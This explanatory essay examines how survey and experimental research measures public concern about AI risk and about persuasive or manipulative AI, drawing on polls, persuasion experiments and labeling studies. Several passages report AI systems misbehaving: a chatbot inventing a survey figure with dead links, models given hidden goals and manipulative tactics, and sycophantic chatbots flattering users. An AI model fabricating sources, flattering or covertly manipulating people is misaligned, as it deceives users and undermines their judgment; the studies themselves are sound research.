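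Wilson also treats an effect size, a Cohen's f of 0.228, as evidence that the texts moderately increased concern. That figure actually describes how far the average ratings of the four texts differed from one another. It follows from the test that compared them, which gave F = 1.67 for four groups and 100 people:

f = √(1.67 × 3 / 96) ≈ 0.228

The differences between the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.179). Because f measures only differences between texts, it would be zero whether all four were equally persuasive or all were ineffective.

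Graham and Coppock recommend a two-part question instead. People first give their present opinion, then say what they would have answered if they had not known the information. The two-part question got the direction of change wrong in 3 of the 20 comparisons. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports a similar improvement. When asked about change after a new COVID variant emerged, 39% said they were more concerned, compared with 17% under the two-part version. People still have to guess what they would have thought, and they tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were.

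### Ratings of the "whycare" chatbot

In October 2025, Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* introduced "whycare", a chatbot that argues that AI may kill everyone and invites visitors to object. After a reply, it asks how helpful the reply was, from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46 out of 10. *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, on the website of Samin's AI safety groups (AIGSI × AISGF), describes users as having moved "nearly halfway" towards a completely changed mind.

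This scale mixes two questions, since "Not at all" describes how helpful the reply was and "Completely changed my mind" describes its effect on the visitor's beliefs. Suppose Ruth, the invented librarian who already puts the risk of extinction at 20%, gets a clear explanation of something she had half understood. She could choose 8 because the reply helped her a lot, or 0 because it didn't change her mind. A sceptic who found the reply useful but unconvincing might choose 5, and so might someone who is now half persuaded.

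Real visitors seem to have had the same difficulty, since people who already agreed gave both zeros and positive ratings. One person who gave a 0 said they had already been convinced, and Samin later said that most of the zeros seemed to come from effective altruists and people who already agreed. But AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, which Samin found suspicious because they presumably hadn't changed their minds.

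The scale doesn't record the direction of a change either. Someone who arrives worried, finds the arguments weak and leaves reassured could truthfully say the chatbot had completely changed their mind. The rating also covers only one reply, so it can't show what the visitor believed by the end of the conversation or a week later.

Visitors who leave without rating anything don't count at all. One person who tried the chatbot was reluctant to enter their age and profession before getting an answer, and another asked a short question and got a wall of text. People put off in these ways may simply close the page. Samin hasn't said how many visitors gave no rating, but suppose there were 200 visitors and the 176 who stayed silent would have given an average of 1. The average for everyone would then be

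(24 × 4.46 + 176 × 1) / 200 ≈ 1.4

instead of 4.46. Samin called this kind of selection his main concern about the ratings.

He later looked separately at visitors from the group's advertisements. They had the same median rating but a noticeably higher average. The average for all visitors had fallen after he posted the link on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both findings support his view that people who already agreed were lowering the average. They don't show what the remaining visitors meant by a 5, and the visitors from advertisements had also chosen to click, stay and rate.

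High ratings would not show that the chatbot had persuaded people with accurate information. It gave one forum member a made-up survey figure with links that led nowhere. Samin replied that such inventions were rare and that the page had a warning about false links. He added that, in the same conversation, the chatbot had denied that surveys showed an overwhelming majority of researchers expecting a substantial risk of extinction. Another member asked whether someone could use the same kind of chatbot to persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin thought the chatbot's success depended on being right, but he kept its instructions private because someone might adapt them to argue for anything. Randomly assigning visitors to this chatbot or to one that argued the opposite case would test how much being right matters. AI Impacts' control argument about music production had a similar purpose.

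When Samin announced the chatbot on the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory suggested replacing the rating with the Observatory's open question about causes of extinction, asked before and after using the chatbot. The commenter thought about 300 participants from Prolific would be enough. Samin called this a great idea and said he would look into Prolific. Asking the question beforehand would at least show which visitors already had AI in mind, and everyone recruited for the test would be expected to answer, whether or not they liked the chatbot.

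### Asking the same question before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory has used its open question to test arguments since December 2022. In that month's study, which had no control group, 500 Americans and Dutch people listed three causes of extinction, read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and then listed three causes again. The researchers counted people as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up. The share of these "conversions" ranged from 26% to 64% across the ten articles and videos, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI this century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

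The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the results for six of the items:

| Item | Added AI or moved it up | Rise in average probability | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
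| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust, since more than 80% of participants trusted the first four outlets and fewer than two-thirds trusted Fox News. That may be right, but only 50 people saw each item, and The Economist's lead over CNN was 26 people to 24. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between The Economist and Fox News in about one comparison in 45, and more often when the comparison is between the highest and lowest of seven. The ranking also depends on the question, since the Fox News video raised concern the least but raised participants' estimates of the probability of extinction as much as The Economist did.

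Someone who has just read about AI and extinction will easily think of AI when asked what might cause extinction. An article about supervolcanoes would probably lead many people to list supervolcanoes too. Some of the 40% may therefore have been reminded rather than persuaded. To find out how many, the Observatory could give some participants an article that describes the danger from AI and argues that it is negligible. If that article "converted" 30% of its readers, reminding people of AI would explain most of the measured effect. The concern question is less affected by this problem because it mentions AI both times.

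Counting only movements in one direction also makes any article look effective. In the first study, the researchers counted a higher probability of extinction as increased awareness and a lower one as no effect. By that rule, AI Impacts' arguments would count as successful with 20% of respondents, although another 15% moved the other way. Even an article that did nothing would have a success rate above zero, because some people answer a little differently every time. The Observatory's averages are better evidence because rises and falls cancel out. The average rise of 6.8 percentage points is about five times what AI Impacts found, perhaps because the participants saw whole articles and videos, and because fewer people had heard the case for AI risk in December 2022.

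A related problem is regression to the mean. An unusually low or high score is partly luck, so the same person's next score tends to be closer to the average. Suppose 30% of people consider AI one of several possible causes of human extinction, and each of them names it 40% of the time when asked. In the first questionnaire, 12% of the sample names AI, as happened in April 2023, and another 18% could have named it but didn't. If everyone answers again without reading anything, 40% of that 18% name AI this time, so about 7% of the sample appears to have been persuaded. Another 7% drops AI from the list, so the total is still 12%.

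People who answer twice within a few minutes remember what they wrote, so the real figure is probably lower. But the same thing happens whenever researchers select people who started with low scores. If a campaign group tested a video only on people who had said they were "not at all concerned", their average would rise even if the video were blank, because some of them had chosen the lowest answer by accident and none of them could score lower.

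### What the first questionnaire does

The first questionnaire can also affect answers to the second. It shows people what the researcher is interested in, so those who want to be helpful can shift their answers in the direction they think the researcher wants. It also gives people an answer to defend or move away from. Those who want to appear consistent will repeat their first answer, which hides any real change in their views.

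*Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) tested for such distortions and found little or none. Asking beforehand also made the estimates much more precise, because people differ far more in how concerned they are than in how much an argument changes their concern. If the answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the variance of the change is 2 × (1 − 0.8), or 40%, of the variance of a single answer. Comparing changes in 400 people is then as precise as comparing single answers from 1,000.

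Many researchers have since adopted the method, although *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that the evidence came from only six experiments on convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw therefore ran a partial replication with 13,163 American adults, reported in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. Another version of the paper states the conclusion in its title, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*.

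This research concerns experiments that also assign people to groups at random. If answering twice makes everyone slightly more worried, it does so in both groups, so the difference between them stays the same. The Observatory's studies had one group for each item and no untreated group, so an effect of answering twice would have counted as an effect of the article.

The research organisation Clearer Thinking tried to check whether its own survey had made people more worried about AI. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about AI, read about 16 possible problems, from deepfakes to superintelligence, and then rated their general concern again. But to assess whether the study made people more concerned, Travis M.'s *Study Report* compares two random halves of the sample rather than the ratings before and after. One half read only one-sentence definitions of the problems, and the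 other also read longer descriptions with examples. The longer descriptions raised concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant.

That result is weak evidence about whether taking the survey made people more worried, because both groups had read about all 16 problems. It is also weak evidence that details make no difference. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.18, so the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.3.

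One explanation the report offers for the small effect is a ceiling effect, in which people already score so close to the top of a scale that it can't record a further rise. Someone who is already "extremely concerned" about deepfakes can't give a higher answer after reading a frightening story about them. But the median of participants' average scores across the 16 problems was 2.63 out of 4, so most participants could have scored higher. The ceiling probably explains only part of the small effect. The report's suggestion that many participants may already have made up their minds fits better, since 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

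Ceilings also distort comparisons between audiences. If a video would raise everyone's concern by two points on a ten-point scale, people who start at 4 will rise to 6, but people who start at 9 can only rise to 10. The video will seem to work twice as well on the less worried group. A scale with more room at the top, or a statement fewer people already agree with, reduces the problem.

### Comparing randomly assigned groups

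Random assignment lets researchers estimate Y(0), the answer people would have given without reading the argument, from other people who didn't read it. As in the split-ballot experiments on wording, the groups differ only by chance, so both should have the same urge to change their answers.

The result still depends on what the control group gets. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* gives the example of a drug that looks beneficial against a placebo but useless against an existing treatment. Likewise, an article about AI risk could look persuasive compared with no article but much less so compared with what people would otherwise have read about AI that day.

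In an early experiment on AI risk in 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander assigned his readers one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI could be dangerous. The fifth, a placebo by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, 3,627 people took part. The main outcome, which Alexander had chosen in advance, was their concern about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10.

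Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points after reading. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, which is better evidence that the essays worked than the before-and-after rise. The four AI essays did not differ significantly from one another. All five groups had averages between 5 and 6, so the gap between the placebo and even the best essay was less than one point.

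Alexander worried that people would remember their first answer and raise it to please him, so only half the sample answered the questions before reading. The half that didn't ended up with much the same results as the half that did. This suggests that the first questionnaire didn't distort the results, but it doesn't rule out politeness. A commenter argued that people are more likely to agree with something when the person asking is clearly trying to convince them, and wondered whether the result would hold if someone "less beloved" ran the experiment. Alexander replied that some readers of the placebo hadn't realised it was one and complained that they couldn't see what it had to do with AI.

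Demand effects like this may be rarer than the commenter feared. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), Mummolo and Peterson replicated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers were trying to show. They found that this didn't change the results, and that even paying people to answer as the researchers expected didn't do so consistently. A post on a statistics blog, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), gives an explanation from another researcher, Sood, that people don't try to please the experimenter because they are hardly paying attention. If so, they may not take in the argument either, and the experiment will understate its effect on people who read it properly. Alexander's readers were unusual in both their attention and their motive to please, since 70% said they had finished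 the essay and they were reading it on the site of a writer they liked.

Researchers can measure experimenter demand by creating it on purpose, as *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes. In a test of an AI essay, they would tell some people that they expected higher concern and others that they expected lower concern. If the two groups' answers differed by only 0.1 points, politeness could not account for a 0.5-point rise in concern after reading the essay. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem and that this method works well when doubts remain.

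### How long the effect lasts

The alarm a person feels just after reading an essay may fade within days. When Alexander questioned his readers again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and every AI essay still had a significantly larger effect than the placebo. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) similarly found that five opinion pieces moved readers' opinions by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and that the effects lasted at least a month. Most tests of AI arguments have no follow-up. The Observatory did not measure how long its conversions lasted, though it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

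Only 2,347 of Alexander's readers returned for the follow-up, 35% fewer than had started. Drop-out cannot explain the rise, which took place within the first session, although one commenter suggested that it could account for all of it because those who left might have found the subject repellent. But drop-out could make the effect seem more durable than it was, if readers unimpressed by the AI essays were less likely to return.

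The experiment also had an unusual audience, in which 60% of readers already knew the debate about AI risk fairly well and only about 2% had never heard of it. Scores rose by 0.8 points among readers with "a little familiarity", which Alexander did not consider very different from the overall rise of 0.5 given the smaller sample. With so few newcomers, the experiment can't show how the essays would affect the general public.

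### Fearful and hopeful messages

Johanna, who wrote a master's dissertation at Oxford on communicating AI risk, ran a randomized experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group served as a control, and each of the others read an article about how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe. The first article described only the danger, the second emphasized promising ways to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk on a scale from 1 to 7 and gave their opinions on policy.

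The fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were not significant.

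The control group makes this better evidence than the Observatory's that reading about AI risk can change people's answers about it. The evidence about fear is weaker. As a commenter from the Observatory pointed out, there was only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could have caused the differences between them. Johanna asked readers what they had felt and found that fear was linked to seeing a greater risk, but readers who felt afraid may have been inclined to see a greater risk anyway. Several fearful and several hopeful articles, assigned at random, would separate tone from content. Johanna also warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes some chance findings likely.

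### Asking which message is the most compelling

The Seismic Foundation, which works on engaging the public with AI's risks, seemed to find the opposite about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

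This method, called maximum difference scaling, requires people to choose between messages, much as a conjoint experiment requires them to choose between options. Each person saw each message about three times on average, alongside varying sets of other messages, so the researchers could rank the messages quite precisely.

But every "most compelling" answer comes with a "least compelling" one, so one theme can score above zero only if another scores below zero. Some theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had frightened everyone, or if none had had any effect. The test had no control group and didn't measure people's beliefs before or afterwards, so it can't show that warnings about extinction fail to increase concern. Johanna's fearful article did increase perceived risk compared with the control group, and the Seismic ranking doesn't contradict that.

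According to a University of Zurich statement republished by WordDisk, a study at the university found that texts about existential threats increased people's fear of those scenarios, but people were still much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. The average for mental health was well below zero, but would have been about zero without one message about an AI therapist that made a person doubt what was real. Trippenbach and colleagues report that existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its low ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in who was sampled, but it could still be due to three weak messages.

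The study also measured only predicted behaviour, since respondents judged which message would make them most likely to act but had no petition to sign. The focus groups in the same paper suggest that this difference matters. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected their own employment with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. To find out which theme gets people to act, the foundation could randomly assign people to see a message about jobs, one about extinction or no message, and count how many in each group sign a petition.

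## Measuring attitudes to AI that persuades

People who worry about persuasive AI have to guess about the future, as people who worry about extinction from AI do, but they also have to judge how easily a conversation with a machine could change their own minds. This is hard because successful persuasion usually feels like learning something or thinking a question through, so someone whose opinion has shifted may honestly report that nobody influenced them. People can report only the attempts they noticed, which were probably the clumsier ones.

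### What the polls ask

In the ABC News poll, which listed several possible risks, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The figure was 67% among adults under 50, 68% among Democrats and 55% among Republicans. The words "without AI" suggest dependence rather than manipulation. Someone who can't plan a meal or write a letter without a chatbot fits the description even if the chatbot has never tried to change their opinion. The item also refers to "people", so it doesn't show how many respondents fear for their own judgment.

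Scripps News asked registered voters about their experience with political advertisements. More than four in ten said they had seen something in one that they thought was real and later found out was generated by AI. Another 30% said they had seen something they weren't sure about. Mistaking a fake for something real is different from being persuaded by it. A voter could believe a fake video and still vote as planned, or recognise it as fake and still come to dislike the candidate.

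The answers also depend on whether people find out they were fooled. Suppose AI-made advertisements fooled 60% of voters, and 70% of those voters later learned the truth. The poll would find 42%, close to the actual poll's result. If the next campaign's fakes fooled only 50%, but 90% of those voters found out because journalists had got better at exposing them, the poll would find 45%. It would show a rise even though fewer voters had been fooled. Many viewers in 2026 may never have found out. Scripps cites an analysis by the Wesleyan Media Project, which found AI in at least 164 advertisements by early September, 69% of them without any disclosure. The poll's margin of error, already too small for its sample, doesn't account for any of this.

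In April, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found 73% against AI recommending how people should vote and 8% in favour. That is a clear objection to open advice, but a chatbot can also push a policy without saying so. California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence*, which reports the news outlet's poll of readers, came closer to hidden influence. It found that 96% agreed that AI responses can influence important decisions without users realising it. However, the readers volunteered to take part, and the word "can" makes the statement very hard to reject. Respondents also couldn't draw on their own experience of hidden influence, since nobody can recall an influence they didn't notice.

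### Judging oneself and judging others

People often expect a message to affect others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. Views of AI's risks follow a similar pattern. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American, and 23% for themselves.

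The gap suggests that many people underrate their own risk or overrate everybody else's. Some, such as a retired farmer who never uses a chatbot, have good reason to think they are safer than average, but a representative sample is average as a whole. The gap doesn't seem to come from a habit of giving milder answers about oneself, because the answers about benefits barely differed, with 19% expecting AI to be very or extremely beneficial for the average American and 21% for themselves. The question covered all kinds of risk, so the gap may be larger or smaller for persuasion.

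In Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* (2025), 57% were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI-generated content and 34% were not. The Yale Youth Poll in spring 2026 tested this ability by showing participants headshots, some from a photo library and some made by an image generator. According to The Nation (2026), a majority of Americans were highly confident, but 80% of those aged 18 to 34 identified the AI images only half the time, which is no better than guessing. A few headshots are a crude test of any one person, but the result suggests that many people are overconfident. To find out whether people can also resist an argument, researchers have to try to persuade them.

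### The AI Security Institute's experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and several universities. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions balanced between left and right.

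Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements of a political opinion, chatted with the model for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. In the treatment group, the model was instructed to argue for a particular position. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10.5. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. The paper's percentage points measure the average change in agreement, not the share of people who changed sides. A ten-point effect could mean that everybody moved by ten points, or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

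The most effective of eight strategies was to supply facts and evidence, which beat a simple instruction to be persuasive by 2.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI, added only 0.43 points on average. Someone who has just read many facts will probably feel informed, and may well answer "no" when a pollster asks whether AI has ever manipulated them. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. AISI's own summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, notes that this doesn't mean false claims persuade better than true ones, since a model that has to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones.

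### Labels and warnings

If wariness of AI protected people from persuasion, telling them that AI wrote a message should weaken its effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told people that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale.

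In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The experiment ran in July 2026, a week before a European Union rule on identifying chatbots took effect. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

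The third study concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts in their lives with an AI system. The researchers measured how far participants thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

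| What people learned | Study | Influence on them | Their view of the message or chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | 0.1 points more than without a label (not significant) | No significant change in judged accuracy |
| The chatbot is AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Support rose 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without a label | No meaningful change in warmth or perceived manipulation |
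| The chatbot's goal and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Support rose 6.3 points | Colder and more manipulative |
| The chatbot is AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| The chatbot may agree with them even when they are wrong | Ibrahim and colleagues | No reliable reduction | Less objective and less trusted |

Plain AI labels may fail in chatbot conversations because people already know they are talking to AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Prior knowledge can't explain the result for written messages, however. Only 31% of Gallegos and colleagues' participants who saw no label thought AI had written the text, compared with 95% of those who saw the AI label. Most people therefore learned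 something new from the label, but its effect was still unlikely to exceed about two points in either direction. Americans may be wary of AI in general and still judge an argument by the facts it presents.

Learning what the chatbot had been instructed to do made far more difference, cutting the shift in half, although people who had read the instructions still moved by 6.3 points. Some of that movement may come from answering twice, which the experiment can't rule out because everyone talked to the persuasive chatbot. The comparison between labels is sound because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assigned them at random.

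The same experiment shows a serious problem with asking people whether AI has manipulated them. The group that learned the chatbot's goal rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than the group that saw only the AI label, but changed their answers half as much. A poll that relied on those ratings would misidentify which group the chatbot had influenced more. How manipulated people felt seems to have depended more on what they knew about the chatbot than on how much it changed their answers.

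The sycophancy warning had the opposite weakness. It changed people's opinion of the chatbot without reliably changing its influence, possibly because it described only a general tendency. People can accept that a chatbot may agree with someone who is wrong and still think it is right in their own case. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure named the exact position the chatbot would defend, which made it harder for people to treat their own case as an exception. The studies also measured different outcomes, and people may give up an opinion about tuition fees or taxes more easily than the belief that they were right in a quarrel.

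### Bias that people don't notice

In spring 2026, YouGov asked Americans in the abstract how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, and 56% had little or no trust, while 32% had at least a fair amount. But people seem bad at noticing bias that favours them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared comments from people who had used a sycophantic AI with those from people who had used a less flattering one. About 7% of the first group and 8% of the second described their AI as objective or unbiased, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence is limited because most participants didn't mention objectivity either way.

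In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people tried problem-solving tasks with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Their ratings of the chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. One participant noticed that the less sycophantic chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes, but thought this might be because of how they had phrased their requests.

People may rate a chatbot lower for being impartial. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that an objective chatbot scored an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. Participants also trusted the objective chatbot about half a point less than the ordinary version. If respondents to a poll on trust in AI think of chatbots they have used, their answers may partly measure how often those chatbots agreed with them.

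### Changing minds and getting signatures

Most of these experiments measure what people think, but much of the worry about persuasive AI is about what it could get people to do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part twice. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of several real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. A control group talked to AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

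Participants who said they were willing to sign then went to a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click to sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. A completed signature is therefore less likely than an answer on a scale to reflect politeness towards the researchers.

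In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points and increased donations to the organisation behind it by £0.08 on average. When people could switch other money from that organisation to another charity, the conversation made them 11.3 points more likely to leave it where it was. Participants also clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised money for the cause, but that effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty. The second experiment, in March 2026, used newer models and different strategies. Signing rose by 19.7 points, and the share who directed a small donation to the organisation rose by 6.1 points.

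The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These numbers leave a lot of room for error. An approximate 95% range for a correlation r based on n conditions comes from

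atanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

after converting the two ends back with tanh. That gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Even a strong relationship could therefore have gone undetected among the eight strategies. The correlations also compare groups, so they don't show that the individuals who signed were different people from those who changed their minds.

The prompts that told models to supply facts about the issue provide better evidence. In the first experiment, they raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but both increased signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second, the factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies, including emotional appeals and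 concrete plans for action, had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading people differs from mobilising them. Opinions moved mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Their checks suggest this wasn't just a ceiling effect. An existing supporter who signs because of a chatbot could truthfully tell a pollster that AI had not changed their mind. A survey of opinions would miss that influence even if everybody answered honestly and knew themselves well.

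But signing a petition is easy, and the researchers paid these people to have the conversation. The results don't show that a chatbot could get them to change their diet or refuse a vaccine.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate manipulation from persuasion in general. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements.

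One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such instructions. A third read a set of one-sided cards. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both models changed beliefs and persuaded people to agree to sign petitions more often than the cards did, but the differences between the two models were not significant.

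Beliefs changed less often in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those that disparaged other groups or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. People may recognise guilt-tripping and resist it, or the model may have turned to guilt when somebody was already resisting, in which case the failure to persuade led to the tactic. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour.

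The size of the effects depends on several design choices. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 10 to 45 doesn't. The cards were also designed to persuade, so the results show how much more effective AI was than a one-sided leaflet. AI looked weakest on health, where the cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually effective.

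Behaviour was measured less independently of opinion than in the British petition experiments, because participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion. Nobody who ended up disagreeing with the model could be counted as signing for its side. The charities were also fictitious, though participants didn't know that. Results from India differed from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from Britain and the United States may not hold elsewhere.

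### Receiving a message and accepting it

Paid participants in all these experiments have already done something that a campaign would find difficult to arrange, which is to start talking to the chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build on the political scientist John Zaller's account of persuasion, in which a person must first receive a message and can only then accept it. In its simplest form,

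effect on everyone approached = share who receive the message × average effect on those who do

In a paid experiment, nearly everyone starts the conversation, so the experiment measures only what happens after that. Participants in AISI's experiments could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven turns on average. They evidently found the conversation interesting, but that doesn't show that they would have started it without pay.

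Chen and colleagues first compared a chatbot with a video of a teacher arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower college fees. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be a human or an AI.

The researchers then tried to recruit people outside a survey by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If those conversations had the same lasting effect of 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisements would be about 0.04 points (0.009 × 5). Visitors to the "whycare" chatbot came without being paid, but they too were the few who chose to start a conversation.

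Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison favors the chatbot because they assumed that its effect would be as large in real life as in the survey, but reduced the video's effect to 1% of its survey value, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would make the video's effect 0.7 points. At $50 per 1,000 viewings, the video would then cost $0.05 / 0.007, or about $7, per voter persuaded.

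Ignoring whether people would start a conversation can also hide the protective effect of wariness. Suppose 0.5% of wary people and 2% of everyone else would start talking to a campaign's chatbot, and that talking to it shifts anyone's views by 5 points. A paid experiment would show no difference between the two groups, but outside the experiment the average effect on wary people would be a quarter of the effect on everyone else. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this gap in their own study, since participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before moving on, while real voters could read the disclosure and leave.

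This protection works only if people have to decide whether to start talking to a chatbot. Somebody who already asks one about recipes and tax forms has made that decision before politics comes up. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and they expect the risk of mass persuasion to grow as use spreads.

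## What a click on an advertisement shows

Chen and colleagues offered people $1 to talk to their chatbot, and only 0.9% of those who saw the offer sent the chatbot two messages. Mikhail Samin's groups don't pay people, but their advertisements about AI risk are clicked about 5% of the times they are shown. Clicking is easier than writing two messages, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 5% is still high. AIGSI × AISGF compares it with a benchmark of 0.2–0.6% for Reddit, the discussion website where the advertisements run, and calls the results extraordinary. They probably are extraordinary as advertising, but they are harder to interpret as evidence of concern, because the click rate doesn't measure how worried people were, whether they clicked or scrolled past.

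### From the message to the click

The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement is shown, and the cost per click is the money spent divided by the number of clicks. Both depend on a series of steps, most of which happen before anyone can react to the advertisement.

| Step | What happens | What can change the click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The advertiser writes the text and picks an image | A headline that teases |
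| Audience | The advertiser says who may see it, for example by country or interest | Choosing people who already follow AI |
| Auction | Advertisers bid for a place on a user's screen | The platform's guess about who will respond |
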